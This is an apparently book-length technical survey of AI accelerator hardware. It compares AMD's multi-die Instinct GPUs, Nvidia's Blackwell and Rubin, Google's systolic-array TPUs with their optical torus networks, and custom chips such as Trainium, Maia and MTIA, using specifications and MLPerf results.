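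Eight stacks of HBM, each holding 24 GB, sit beside the base dies. Together they provide 192 GB of memory and 5.3 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s on the H100. The extra capacity helps inference because one GPU can hold the KV caches of more conversations. A 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights leaves 10 GB free on an H100, enough for 7 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, and 122 GB on an MI300X, enough for 90.

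AMD can also reuse the same parts in other products. For scientific computing, it replaced two of the eight compute dies with three dies of CPU cores and sold the result as the MI300A.

### A different process for each die

The MI355X, from 2025, shows the advantage of upgrading only part of a chip. AMD moved the compute dies to a 3-nanometre process but kept the base dies on the 6-nanometre one, because SRAM and input-output circuits gain too little from newer processes to justify the cost. A single-die GPU would have had to use the expensive process for everything.

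AMD used the extra transistors for low-precision arithmetic. Each compute unit performs twice as many 16-bit operations per cycle as before, and the chip now supports 4-bit and 6-bit formats. It also computes exponentials for attention at twice the rate, but 64-bit matrix arithmetic runs at half its previous speed.

The MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, partly weakens the argument for cheap base dies. Its compute dies use a 2-nanometre process, but AMD also moved the base dies beneath them to 3 nanometres, citing performance and energy efficiency. The base dies now do more demanding work, with a 192 MB cache that delivers 54 TB/s, about three times the bandwidth of the base-die cache in the MI300X.

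| | MI300X | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Compute dies | 8 at 5 nm | 8 at 3 nm | 8 at 2 nm |
| Base dies | 4 at 6 nm | 2 at 6 nm | 2 at 3 nm |
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 1,307 | 2,500 | 5,030 |
| Dense 4-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | – | 10,000 | 40,260 |
| Memory (GB) | 192 | 288 | 432 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 5.3 | 8 | 23.3 |
| Memory of Nvidia's rival GPU (GB) | 80 (H100) | 270 (B300) | 288 (Rubin) |

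The MI455X has twelve stacks of HBM4, while Rubin has eight. According to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026), each data pin carries about 7.6 billion bits per second, which gives 1.94 TB/s per stack. That is slightly below the industry standard, while Rubin needs 2.4 TB/s per stack. AMD therefore gets more total bandwidth without relying on unusually fast memory, but it has to buy four more of these expensive stacks for each GPU. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* called the bandwidth advantage slight when Nvidia was promising up to 22 TB/s. The advantage is 21% over Nvidia's revised figure of 19.2 TB/s.

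### The Helios rack

Before the MI455X, AMD's scale-up domain had only eight GPUs, each wired directly to the other seven. A GPU could therefore use only a seventh of its link bandwidth to reach any one neighbour. Helios, AMD's new rack, joins 72 MI455X GPUs through twelve switches, and a GPU can use all its link bandwidth to reach any one of the others. Every GPU has three links to every switch, so data passes through only one switch on the way to any other GPU. Each GPU can move 3.6 TB/s, counting both directions.

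The multiple paths also limit how much bandwidth is lost when hardware fails. AMD puts the loss at about 3% when one link fails, 8% when a switch fails and 17% when a tray of two switches fails. These figures are the shares of links that go out of service, so a real job could slow down by a different amount.

The links run over a form of Ethernet, and the cabinet follows a published standard. The Next Web describes this as a bet that data center operators will pay to avoid depending on Nvidia's proprietary NVLink. The cabinet is 1.2 metres wide, about twice the usual width, so per-rack comparisons don't account for the extra floor space.

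According to The Next Web, engineering samples were due to ship in the second half of 2026 and mass production was due to start in the second quarter of 2027. However, *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) reports that the MI455X contributed to a 97% rise in AMD's data center revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as major customers. AMD seems to have sold some of the chips well before mass production was due to start.

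### What the boundaries cost

Moving data between dies takes longer and uses more energy than moving it within one die, and the connections between dies have less bandwidth. In the MI300X, each compute die can read its own 4 MB cache at about 4.3 TB/s, but AMD (2024) rates the compute die's connection to the base die at 2.1 TB/s. Wccftech puts the bandwidth between the two halves of the package at 4.8 TB/s, less than the HBM's 5.3 TB/s.

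Memory access is also uneven, because some HBM stacks are attached to a compute die's own base die and others are further away. By default, the hardware spreads data across all the stacks, so with four base dies, three quarters of a compute die's HBM reads go to a stack attached to another base die. The MI355X has two larger base dies instead, which reduces this share to half. AMD says the simpler layout also lowered delay and power. Using larger base dies departs from the principle of dividing silicon into small pieces, but a large die is less risky on an old, reliable process than on a new one.

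Programmers can avoid the crossing by dividing an MI355X's memory into two pools, so that each half of the chip reads only from its own 144 GB. AMD recommends this for efficiency. But a model that needs more than 144 GB doesn't fit in one half, and keeping a copy of a smaller model in each half uses up much of the extra memory that is one of AMD's main selling points.

The MI455X has a related problem with its cache. According to Chips and Cheese, a compute die can use only the 96 MB of cache on its own base die, and each of the two caches can hold data from anywhere in memory. When both halves need the same weights, both caches store them, so together they hold less than 192 MB of distinct data. In return, compute dies can share results more easily than on the MI300 series, where the hardware had to flush data from a compute die's cache at the end of a kernel before the other dies could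 see it.

Packaging adds to the cost. The MI455X combines twelve logic dies and twelve memory stacks. If each of these 24 parts had a 99.5% chance of being attached correctly, only 89% of packages would work, and each failure could waste expensive parts that had already passed their tests. (The 99.5% is illustrative because AMD does not publish its assembly yields.) TSMC packages both AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs, so the two companies compete for its packaging capacity, and larger packages use more of it.

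### Nvidia's two dies

Nvidia moved to two-die GPUs with Blackwell in 2024. Earlier cards such as the K80 had two GPU dies on one board, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a relatively slow switch connected them. Blackwell's custom link is fast enough for the two dies to work as one GPU.

Nvidia's design gets past the reticle limit but gains little in yield, because each die is still close to the maximum size. Its advantage is having only one boundary between compute dies. Both companies now accept that a leading GPU needs several dies, and their transistor counts are similar, at 336 billion for Nvidia's Rubin and 320 billion for AMD's MI455X.

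### AMD and Nvidia on paper

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared each company's fastest datacenter GPU from each year since 2017. That year, Nvidia's new tensor cores gave it a 5.1-fold lead in 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added matrix cores in 2020, and by 2025 its MI355X was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 at 16 bits. But the MI355X draws 1.27 times as much power, so it does about 12% less 16-bit arithmetic per watt. Nvidia was still ahead with each chip at its fastest precision.

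Two larger gaps in the comparison matter less for AI. AMD is 63 times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic because Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit hardware from the B300. Nvidia is 7 times as fast at 32 bits, but its figure comes from a tensor-core mode that shortens the inputs to 19 bits. AMD dropped hardware support for that 19-bit format in the MI355X, so its figure is for full 32-bit arithmetic.

AMD claims that Helios, its 2026 rack, is 15% faster at 4-bit arithmetic than Nvidia's Rubin rack and has 50% more memory. The specifications support this, with AMD's 40.3 PFLOP/s per GPU 15% above Rubin's dense speed of 35 PFLOP/s. Burke (2026), in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, calls this the first generation in which AMD starts level with Nvidia's flagship rack. AMD's specifications for the MI455X omit its power, so speed per watt cannot yet be compared.

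Del Sozzo and colleagues, whose data end in 2025, doubt that AMD's hardware progress is enough to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia's software is ahead of ROCm, AMD's equivalent.

### Measured results

The best public comparison is MLPerf, a set of tests organized by the industry group MLCommons. Companies run the tests on their own systems and review one another's results, but they also choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) warns that this makes their claims only partly comparable.

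The most useful comparisons are between servers with the same number of GPUs. In the April 2026 inference round, AMD ran Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model, on eight MI355X GPUs. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* reports that they reached 92% of the B300's throughput when all requests were available at the start, 93% when requests arrived over time, and 104% under a stricter limit on delay. The two chips are therefore close on this test, but it puts little strain on the links between GPUs because a dense 70-billion-parameter model fits easily on one GPU.

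Mixture-of-experts models are a harder test of those links. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that in September, a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs had the highest throughput on DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia's largest Blackwell entries used 288 GPUs, so AMD's lead reflects its larger cluster and doesn't show that its chips were faster. On GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, Nvidia's GB300 systems led with both 8 and 72 GPUs. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* (2026) confirms that AMD entered 72 MI355X GPUs on that model. Slow links between AMD's eight-GPU servers might explain Nvidia's lead at 72 GPUs, but not its lead at 8.

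All of these results are for the MI355X. For the MI455X, Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports AMD's claim from November that the chip produced 21,333 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than Rubin's published result. The test had no limit on delay, which favours a GPU with enough memory for very large batches. Software improvements also made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times as fast between the April and September rounds, so a 30% lead over an earlier Nvidia result could disappear quickly. AMD also claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar, but that depends on the prices it assumed.

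AMD's record in training is weaker. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that in the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, Nvidia had the fastest time on all seven tests and was the only company whose chips ran every one. Digital Applied's *MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) puts the MI355X 5–6% behind the B200 on the main language-model tests. The round also included AMD's first training entries on more than one server, according to AMD's statement in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026). The largest used 512 MI300X GPUs to train an image generator. AMD says this matched Nvidia's largest entry, but that can be true only of the image-generation test, because an Nvidia system with 8,192 GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in the same round. Schilling's *MLPerf Training v6.1* (2026) reports that Nvidia had reached 10,240 GPUs by November.

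## The case for systolic arrays: Google's TPU from v1 to Ironwood

Nvidia and AMD put matrix units inside a processor that can run any parallel program. Google started instead with an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one class of work. If nearly all of that work is matrix multiplication, a designer can use the chip's area for one very large matrix multiplier and the memory that feeds it. A neural network performs much the same operations in the same order on every input, so a compiler, the software that turns a program into a chip's instructions, can plan data movement in advance. The chip then doesn't need caches or thousands of threads to hide unpredictable delays.

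Google committed to this idea in 2013, when its engineers projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing its data centers needed. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting chip, which Google designed, built and deployed in 15 months. Control logic takes up just 2% of the die, compared with 30% for arithmetic and 37% for data buffers.

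### How the array multiplies

The multiplier is a systolic array, a square grid of cells that each hold one weight and perform one MAC per clock cycle. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one cell right each cycle, while running sums move one cell down.

Suppose a 2 × 2 array multiplies an input matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a weight matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It first loads 5 and 6 into the top cells and 7 and 8 into the bottom ones. The inputs 1 and 3 then enter the top row in cycles 1 and 2. The inputs 2 and 4 enter the bottom row one cycle later, in cycles 2 and 3, so that each arrives at the same time as the partial sum its product is added to.

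| Cycle | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | – |
| 3 | – | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The sums that leave the bottom row form the answer, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The array reads each input from memory once and uses it twice, because it passes through two cells.

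In an n × n array, each input passes through n cells. A full array therefore performs n² MACs per cycle, while only n new inputs enter at the left and n finished sums leave at the bottom. Up to n weights also enter from the top when the array is loading its next set. With n = 128, the array performs 16,384 MACs per cycle while taking in 128 new inputs. Jouppi and colleagues chose this arrangement to save energy, because reading a large SRAM takes much more power than the arithmetic.

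### Why cells sit idle

Each of the four cells in the example worked for only half of the cycles. In general, M rows of input take M + 2n − 2 cycles to pass through an n × n array, and each cell works for M of them. A single multiplication with 128 rows of input would keep a 128 × 128 array 34% busy and a 256 × 256 array 20% busy, even if the weights filled every cell. *How to Think About TPUs*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that this loss occurs only at the start of a long job, because the inputs for the next block of weights can follow directly behind the current ones.

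Badly shaped matrices are a more lasting problem. Software has to cut a K × N weight matrix into n × n tiles and pad the ones at the edges with zeros. The share of cells that hold useful weights is

utilization = (K × N) / (n² × ⌈K/n⌉ × ⌈N/n⌉)

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This gives:

| Weight matrix | 128 × 128 array | 256 × 256 array |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 100% | 25% |
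| 129 × 129 | 25% | 25% |
| 128 × 4,096 | 100% | 50% |
| 600 × 600 | 88% | 61% |
| 8,192 × 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

The large layers of a language model fit either array well, but attention fits less well. Llama 3 70B has keys of length 128, so comparing a token with 4,096 earlier ones has the shape in the third row and fills only half of the larger array.

Small batches leave a systolic array idle part of the time, even when the memory can keep up. The first TPU needs 256 cycles to load a tile of weights. It loads the next tile while it works on the current one, but with fewer than 256 rows of input, the array finishes early and sits idle until the next tile is ready.

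Jouppi and colleagues modelled a 512 × 512 version of their chip and found that it would have been slightly slower on average. For a 600 × 600 matrix, the real array needs nine tiles and 18 microseconds. The larger one would need only four tiles, but each would take four times as long to load, for a total of 32 microseconds.

### The first TPU against a CPU and a GPU

TPU v1 ran only inference. Its 256 × 256 array multiplied 8-bit integers at 700 MHz, for a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with two chips Google was using at the time, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two dies in Nvidia's K80, a Kepler GPU. Their benchmarks were six production programs that represented 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centers.

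On average, with each program weighted by how much Google used it, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. It did 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 29 times as much as the GPU, or 34 and 16 times as much if the host server's power is included. Its speed advantage over the GPU varied widely, from none on one recurrent network, an older type of language model, to 60 times on another program.

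Part of the TPU's lead came from a strict deadline. One program had to return 99% of its answers within about 7 milliseconds, which limited the K80 to batches of 16 and 37% of its maximum throughput. The TPU could process batches of 200 within the same deadline and reached 80% of its maximum.

The comparison also favoured the TPU because it used 8-bit integers, while the CPU and GPU used floating-point arithmetic. When Google converted one CPU program to 8-bit integers, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If every program had gained as much, Jouppi and colleagues calculate, the TPU's lead over the CPU in performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. That would still have been a large lead, but the study cannot show how much of it came from the systolic array rather than from short integers, a large on-chip memory and the absence of general-purpose parts.

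Most of the array's capacity went unused. The chip read its weights from ordinary DRAM at 34 GB/s, so it needed about 1,350 MACs per byte of weights to reach its peak. Four of the six programs, which made up 90% of the workload, performed only 64 to 200 MACs per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limited them to 3–13% of peak. The other two were an image-recognition network and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. One of them reached 93% of peak. The other reached 15%, partly because some of its layers were too narrow to fill the array, so about half the cells held no useful weights even when the array was active.

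In the model of the chip, quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the programs three times as fast on average, while a faster clock barely helped. Jouppi and colleagues accept low utilization as long as the idle hardware takes little chip area and power, as an 8-bit MAC does. The TPU had 25 times as many MAC units as the K80 die while using less than half the power.

### From v2 to Ironwood

Training needs floating-point numbers, more memory bandwidth and fast links between chips. TPU v2 added all three in 2017, and its HBM gave it about 20 times the memory bandwidth of v1. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) that v2's basic block diagram still describes every training TPU. Each core has one or more systolic arrays, a vector unit for steps such as softmax, and SRAM that software fills by explicit copy commands. Google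 calls the whole core a TensorCore, which is easy to confuse with the much smaller tensor core in an Nvidia GPU.

TPU v2 also introduced BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. The standard 16-bit format has 5 and 10. The extra exponent bits give BF16 the same range as a 32-bit floating-point number, but with coarser steps. Google had found that neural networks need range more than precision. Nvidia adopted BF16 with Ampere in 2020.

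The table combines figures from Jouppi and colleagues, *How To Scale Your Model* and Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. A pod, or scale-up domain, is the largest group of TPUs that Google's own high-speed links can connect.

| TPU | Year | Array | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | HBM (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 128 × 128 | 46 | 16 | 0.7 | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | 128 × 128 | 123 | 32 | 0.9 | 1,024 |
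| v4 | 2021 | 128 × 128 | 275 | 32 | 1.2 | 4,096 |
| v5e | 2023 | 128 × 128 | 197 | 16 | 0.8 | 256 |
| v5p | 2023 | 128 × 128 | 459 | 96 | 2.8 | 8,960 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 256 × 256 | 918 | 32 | 1.6 | 256 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 256 × 256 | 2,307 | 192 | 7.4 | 9,216 |

TPU v3 doubled the number of arrays and switched to liquid cooling. TPU v4 doubled the number again and added optical switches, which made much larger pods practical. Google then split the fifth generation into v5p, for large training jobs, and v5e, a cheaper chip that has one core instead of two and runs in much smaller pods.

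Trillium, which followed the v5e line, had larger arrays that made it 4.7 times as fast as v5e, but its bandwidth only doubled, so its roofline corner rose from about 240 to 560 operations per byte. That is an odd balance for a chip that Google describes as focused on inference, since decode rarely gets near that intensity. Ironwood corrected this with 4.5 times Trillium's bandwidth, which lowered the corner to about 313. For one user of a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights, Ironwood's memory allows about 105 tokens per second, compared with 69 on the H200, a gain that comes from memory bandwidth and not from the systolic array.

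Ironwood is also the first TPU with native support for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Its FP8 peak is 4,614 TFLOP/s, twice its 16-bit peak, whereas v5p and Trillium ran FP8 no faster than 16-bit arithmetic. Like Nvidia's Blackwell, Ironwood has two compute dies. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes that Ironwood's dies appear to software as two separate devices, while Blackwell's work as one GPU.

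Jouppi and colleagues report that a full pod became 3,600 times as fast from v2 to Ironwood, but that figure compares 16-bit speed on v2 with 8-bit speed on Ironwood. At 16 bits, a pod became about 1,800 times as fast, because each chip is 50 times as fast and a pod has 36 times as many chips. Individual TPUs also caught up with Nvidia's chips. The v2 had about a third of the V100's 16-bit speed, while Ironwood is slightly faster than the B300.

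This record is the best evidence against the argument that only a programmable chip can stay useful as models change. Transformers did not exist when Google designed v2, but they made up 21% of its TPU workload by April 2019 and 74% in 2026, while recurrent networks fell from 29% in 2016 to under 0.5%. The same basic design served both kinds of model. Google's *TPU v4* paper (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) warns that special hardware for recurrent networks would soon have been of little use.

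Google's experience may not carry over to other companies, since its model designers can choose shapes that suit its chips. The TPU has also always done more than multiply matrices. Every training TPU contains SparseCores, small processors that look up entries in the huge tables that recommendation systems use. They take up about 5% of the die and made recommendation models 5 to 7 times as fast on v4.

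### The torus and its optical switches

Each TPU is wired directly to its nearest neighbours, with four links on a flat grid or six on a three-dimensional one. Links also join opposite edges, which turns each row into a ring and the whole grid into a torus. This halves the longest distance along a row, and the number of links per chip stays the same as the pod grows. Each TPU has a built-in router that forwards messages, so the network doesn't need separate switch chips like Nvidia's.

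A torus suits the most common exchange in training, in which all chips add up their corrections to the weights. The chips can pass partial sums around the rings, each sending only to a neighboring chip. In a 2025 talk, Jouppi said that three quarters of Google's workloads kept 99% scaling efficiency on about 3,000 v4 chips.

Closing the rings takes long cables, and a single failed machine can break a large torus. Google solved both problems on v4 with optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. Electrical links connect chips only within a rack, which holds a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, so 96 fibres leave the rack. The two ends of a ring must meet at the same switch, so the 96 fibres go to 48 switches. Each switch can connect 64 cubes, for a total of 4,096 chips. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija,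 2025) shows the same cube in Ironwood, where 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board traces link the chips inside the rack.

Software can therefore build a torus from any working cubes in the pod. A 256-chip job needed 256 adjacent idle chips on v3, but it can use any four cubes on v4. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, so four 2,048-chip jobs take up 128 and leave 16 as spares. The entire optical system accounted for less than 5% of v4's cost and less than 3% of its power, partly because the mirrors only have to hold their position and don't decode the data.

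The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is too slow to direct individual messages, and v4 keeps one arrangement for a whole training job. A message between distant chips passes through the chips between them, taking up to 24 steps in a 16 × 16 × 16 torus. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, any GPU can reach any other through one switch.

A torus is least suited to traffic in which every chip sends data to every other, as in mixture-of-experts models. In a torus of 64 Ironwood chips, 32 links of 100 GB/s connect one half to the other, so the halves can exchange 3.2 TB/s in each direction. The 36 GPUs in half of a Blackwell rack can send about 32 TB/s to the other half, ten times as much. Most of this difference comes from the layout, because total link bandwidth per chip differs much less. Counting both directions, it is 1.2 TB/s for Ironwood (Google, 2025) and 1.8 TB/s for a Blackwell GPU.

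Google can recover some of the loss by reconnecting the fibres into a twisted torus, which shortens the longest routes. Jouppi and colleagues measured 1.63 times the regular torus's all-to-all throughput on 128 v4 chips and 1.31 times on 256. For the TPU 8i, its next inference chip, Google has replaced the torus with a network that needs at most 7 steps instead of 16, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

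Nvidia's advantage applies only within a rack of 72 GPUs. Beyond that, data moves to a slower network and programmers have to plan for two speeds, while an Ironwood job can use thousands of chips on one kind of link. To estimate the benefit, Jouppi and colleagues simulated a v4 system that used Google's links within groups of eight chips and InfiniBand, a standard data center network, between groups. Adding up corrections took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long. Because communication is only part of training, they estimated an overall slowdown of as little as 10% for some models. The larger benefits of the optical network are probably its low cost and its tolerance of failures.

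### Systolic arrays and tensor cores

GPUs have moved much closer to this design. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialize in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory, a description that also fits a TPU. Hopper has an engine for copying tiles, a job that TPU v2 already gave to separate hardware, and Blackwell's Tensor Memory holds running sums, as a dedicated memory did on TPU v1. TPUs have changed less, and although their vector units have become more general, most of the changes since v2 have made the same parts larger or more numerous.

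GPUs and TPUs still differ in the size of their matrix units. The H100 divides its 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s among 528 tensor cores, or 1.9 each, while TPU v5p divides 459 TFLOP/s among eight arrays, or 57 each. A larger unit reads less data for each MAC because it reuses each input more. On TPU v4, each input is used 128 times once it enters an array, compared with four times in Nvidia A100 tensor cores. But smaller units waste less computing capacity when matrices are small or awkwardly shaped.

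GPUs and TPUs also handle memory delays differently. A GPU switches to another warp when one is waiting for data. A TPU core runs a single thread, so it relies on the compiler to schedule data requests early enough. With so few threads, TPU v4 needs only 0.25 MB of registers, compared with the A100's 27 MB, and it has 160 MB of other on-chip memory, compared with the A100's 40 MB. Because one control unit directs thousands of arithmetic units, a TPU is less flexible and handles programs poorly when different pieces of data need different instructions.

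TPU v4 and the A100 are a good pair for measuring the effect because both use a 7-nanometre process. In MLPerf training results with about 4,000 chips each, v4 was 1.15 times as fast as the A100 on BERT, a language model, and 1.67 times as fast on ResNet, an image network, although the A100 has higher peak performance. In separate tests on 64 chips, the A100 drew 1.9 times as much power as v4 on BERT and 1.3 times as much on ResNet. Jouppi and colleagues suggest that the A100's larger registers, smaller on-chip memory and lower reuse of inputs explain the gap, but they could not work out how much each contributes. Nvidia had already announced the H100 when they published in 2023.

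A newer comparison by an outside firm, SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on the B300, all at 8 bits and 100 tokens per second for each user. The tests left out two common ways of speeding up inference (running prefill and decode on separate chips, and drafting several tokens at once) because Google's software did not yet support them. SemiAnalysis expects Ironwood to keep its lead once both sides use them. At 4 bits, Nvidia is still ahead because Ironwood has no native 4-bit arithmetic.

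## The case for chips designed by their largest buyers: Trainium, Maia and MTIA

Google designed its first TPU because it expected to need a huge amount of neural-network computing. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have since started designing chips too, largely because of what GPUs cost. Nvidia is a merchant chip maker (one that sells to anyone), and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has been around 70–75% in recent years. At that margin, a GPU that sells for $40,000 costs $10,000 to $12,000 to make. A company that buys hundreds of thousands of accelerators can pay its own designers and keep much of the difference.

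Such a company also knows what its chips will run, so it can leave out features those programs never use. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that accelerator designers at the conference stressed both fitting chips more closely to their own workloads and avoiding the large vendors' margins. Coburn, Tang and colleagues write in *Meta’s Second Generation AI Chip* (2025) that Meta also wanted protection from unpredictable GPU supplies.

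The table gives the owners' peak ratings. The figures for Meta's four newest chips come from Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*.

| Chip | Year | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit floating-point speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Inferentia | 2019 | 64 | – | 8 | 0.05 |
| Amazon Trainium | 2022 | 190 | 190 | 32 | 0.8 |
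| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 667 | 1,299 | 96 | 2.9 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2025 | 671 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | 2023 | 800 | – | 64 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | 1,268 | 5,072 | 216 | 7.0 |
| Meta MTIA 2i | 2024 | 177 | – | 64–128 | 0.2 |
| Meta MTIA 300 | 2026 | 600 | 1,200 | 216 | 6.1 |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 2026 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 288 | 9.2 |
| Meta MTIA 450 | 2027 (planned) | 3,500 | 7,000 | 288 | 18.4 |
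| Meta MTIA 500 | 2027 (planned) | 5,000 | 10,000 | 384–512 | 27.6 |

### Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium

Amazon bought the chip company Annapurna Labs in 2015, and Annapurna has designed Amazon's accelerators since. Inferentia ran trained models of modest size and used ordinary DRAM. Trainium, built for training, added HBM. Amazon later gave Inferentia2 the same speed and memory as the first Trainium, and it now uses Trainium for both training and running models.

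Each Trainium core contains a 128 × 128 systolic array, like the older TPUs, with separate units for vectors and single numbers and SRAM that software manages directly. According to *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), Nvidia started from a machine that runs thousands of threads and, over successive generations, added units for handling tiles, while Annapurna made the tile the basic unit of work from the beginning.

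Trainium3 is barely faster than Trainium2 at 16 bits. Amazon used the extra silicon to make 8-bit arithmetic almost twice as fast, and it raised the memory bandwidth by 70%. Up to 144 chips form one scale-up domain with 20.7 TB of HBM, the same amount as a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, but with only half the memory bandwidth.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, Trainium3 matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 system on the cost of generating tokens. They credit both the chip's architecture and Amazon's cheap supply chain. A cost comparison can't separate these two effects, because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin and a worse chip sold near cost could still beat it.

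Amazon also has the largest known deployment of these companies. According to *AI Chip Architectures* (Peake), Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips. Amazon said in 2025 that Trainium4 would have at least four times Trainium3's memory bandwidth. According to *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (Schilling, 2026), the company raised its performance targets in December 2026. That month it also introduced Trainium3SR, a variant for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

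### Microsoft's Maia and OpenAI's chip

Microsoft's Maia 100 had high arithmetic throughput but only 64 GB of HBM, less than Nvidia's H100, launched a year earlier. It had hardware for unusual 6-bit and 9-bit number formats. Maia 200, an inference chip, has over three times the memory and almost four times the bandwidth, and it supports the more common 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point formats. It is only about half as fast as Nvidia's B200 at 16-bit arithmetic but slightly faster at 8-bit, which is a reasonable trade for a chip that mostly runs trained models.

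Microsoft began using Maia 200 in an Iowa data center in January 2026 and said the chip delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. Martin considers Microsoft to be at a much earlier stage than its main rivals in developing custom chips, but reports that Maia 200 is gaining traction.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would design an accelerator with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn chip designs into products. The two companies planned to install 10 gigawatts of the systems by the end of 2029. Nvidia plans for 2,500 W of data center power per Rubin GPU, so 10 gigawatts would supply four million chips at the same power per chip. Parekh (2026, *AI*) cites Reuters and expects the first deployment by the end of 2026.

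### Meta's MTIA

Meta has published much more about its chips than Amazon or Microsoft have about theirs, and its early chips are the clearest example of hardware built around one company's workload. Facebook and Instagram use recommendation models to choose posts and advertisements. These models store embeddings, lists of numbers that represent items such as posts, in tables that make up about 90% of the model. For each request, the model looks up the relevant rows and feeds them through a neural network that predicts how the user will respond.

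Meta ranks candidates in stages to save computation. A simple model goes through about a million candidates at 1–10 million operations each, another ranks some 10,000 of them, and a larger one ranks the last 100 at 0.2–2 billion operations each. Even the last stage uses far fewer operations per candidate than a 70-billion-parameter language model uses per token, which is 140 billion.

Because these networks are small, the designers of MTIA 2i could leave out HBM. The chip has 256 MB of SRAM, backed by LPDDR, a cheap, low-power type of DRAM common in phones. To keep the arithmetic units busy at 16-bit precision, a program would need to do about 860 operations for each byte it read from LPDDR, but only 66 for each byte from SRAM. Coburn and colleagues found that SRAM could handle more than 95% of the neural networks' memory accesses and 40–60% of the embedding lookups.

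A server with 24 MTIA 2i chips performs about as well as Meta's server with eight GPUs. On average, MTIA 2i cut the total cost of ownership (buying and running the hardware) by 44%. Across nine production models, Coburn and colleagues report performance per dollar of 1.33 to 2.1 times the GPU's. Performance per watt ranged from 0.8 to 1.21 times the GPU's and averaged almost exactly the same. Meta therefore saved money by paying less for hardware, with no general gain in energy efficiency. This supports the argument about margins and cheaper memory more than the idea that specialized circuits are inherently more efficient.

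Meta did not predict its own needs perfectly either. It built hardware into MTIA 2i for skipping zeros, 8-bit integer arithmetic and decompressing weights, but its production models make little use of any of these. Skipping zeros made some models less accurate, and most of the models use 16-bit weights, which do not compress well. The 8-bit arithmetic usually speeds up a whole model by only a few percent.

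The more general hardware in MTIA 2i proved valuable. Each of the chip's 64 processing elements contains two small programmable cores next to its fixed-function units. New recommendation models with transformer-like attention appeared after Meta had frozen the design, and engineers used the programmable cores to run operations that the fixed-function units handled badly. GPUs would have run these models more easily, but MTIA 2i ran them well enough for production.

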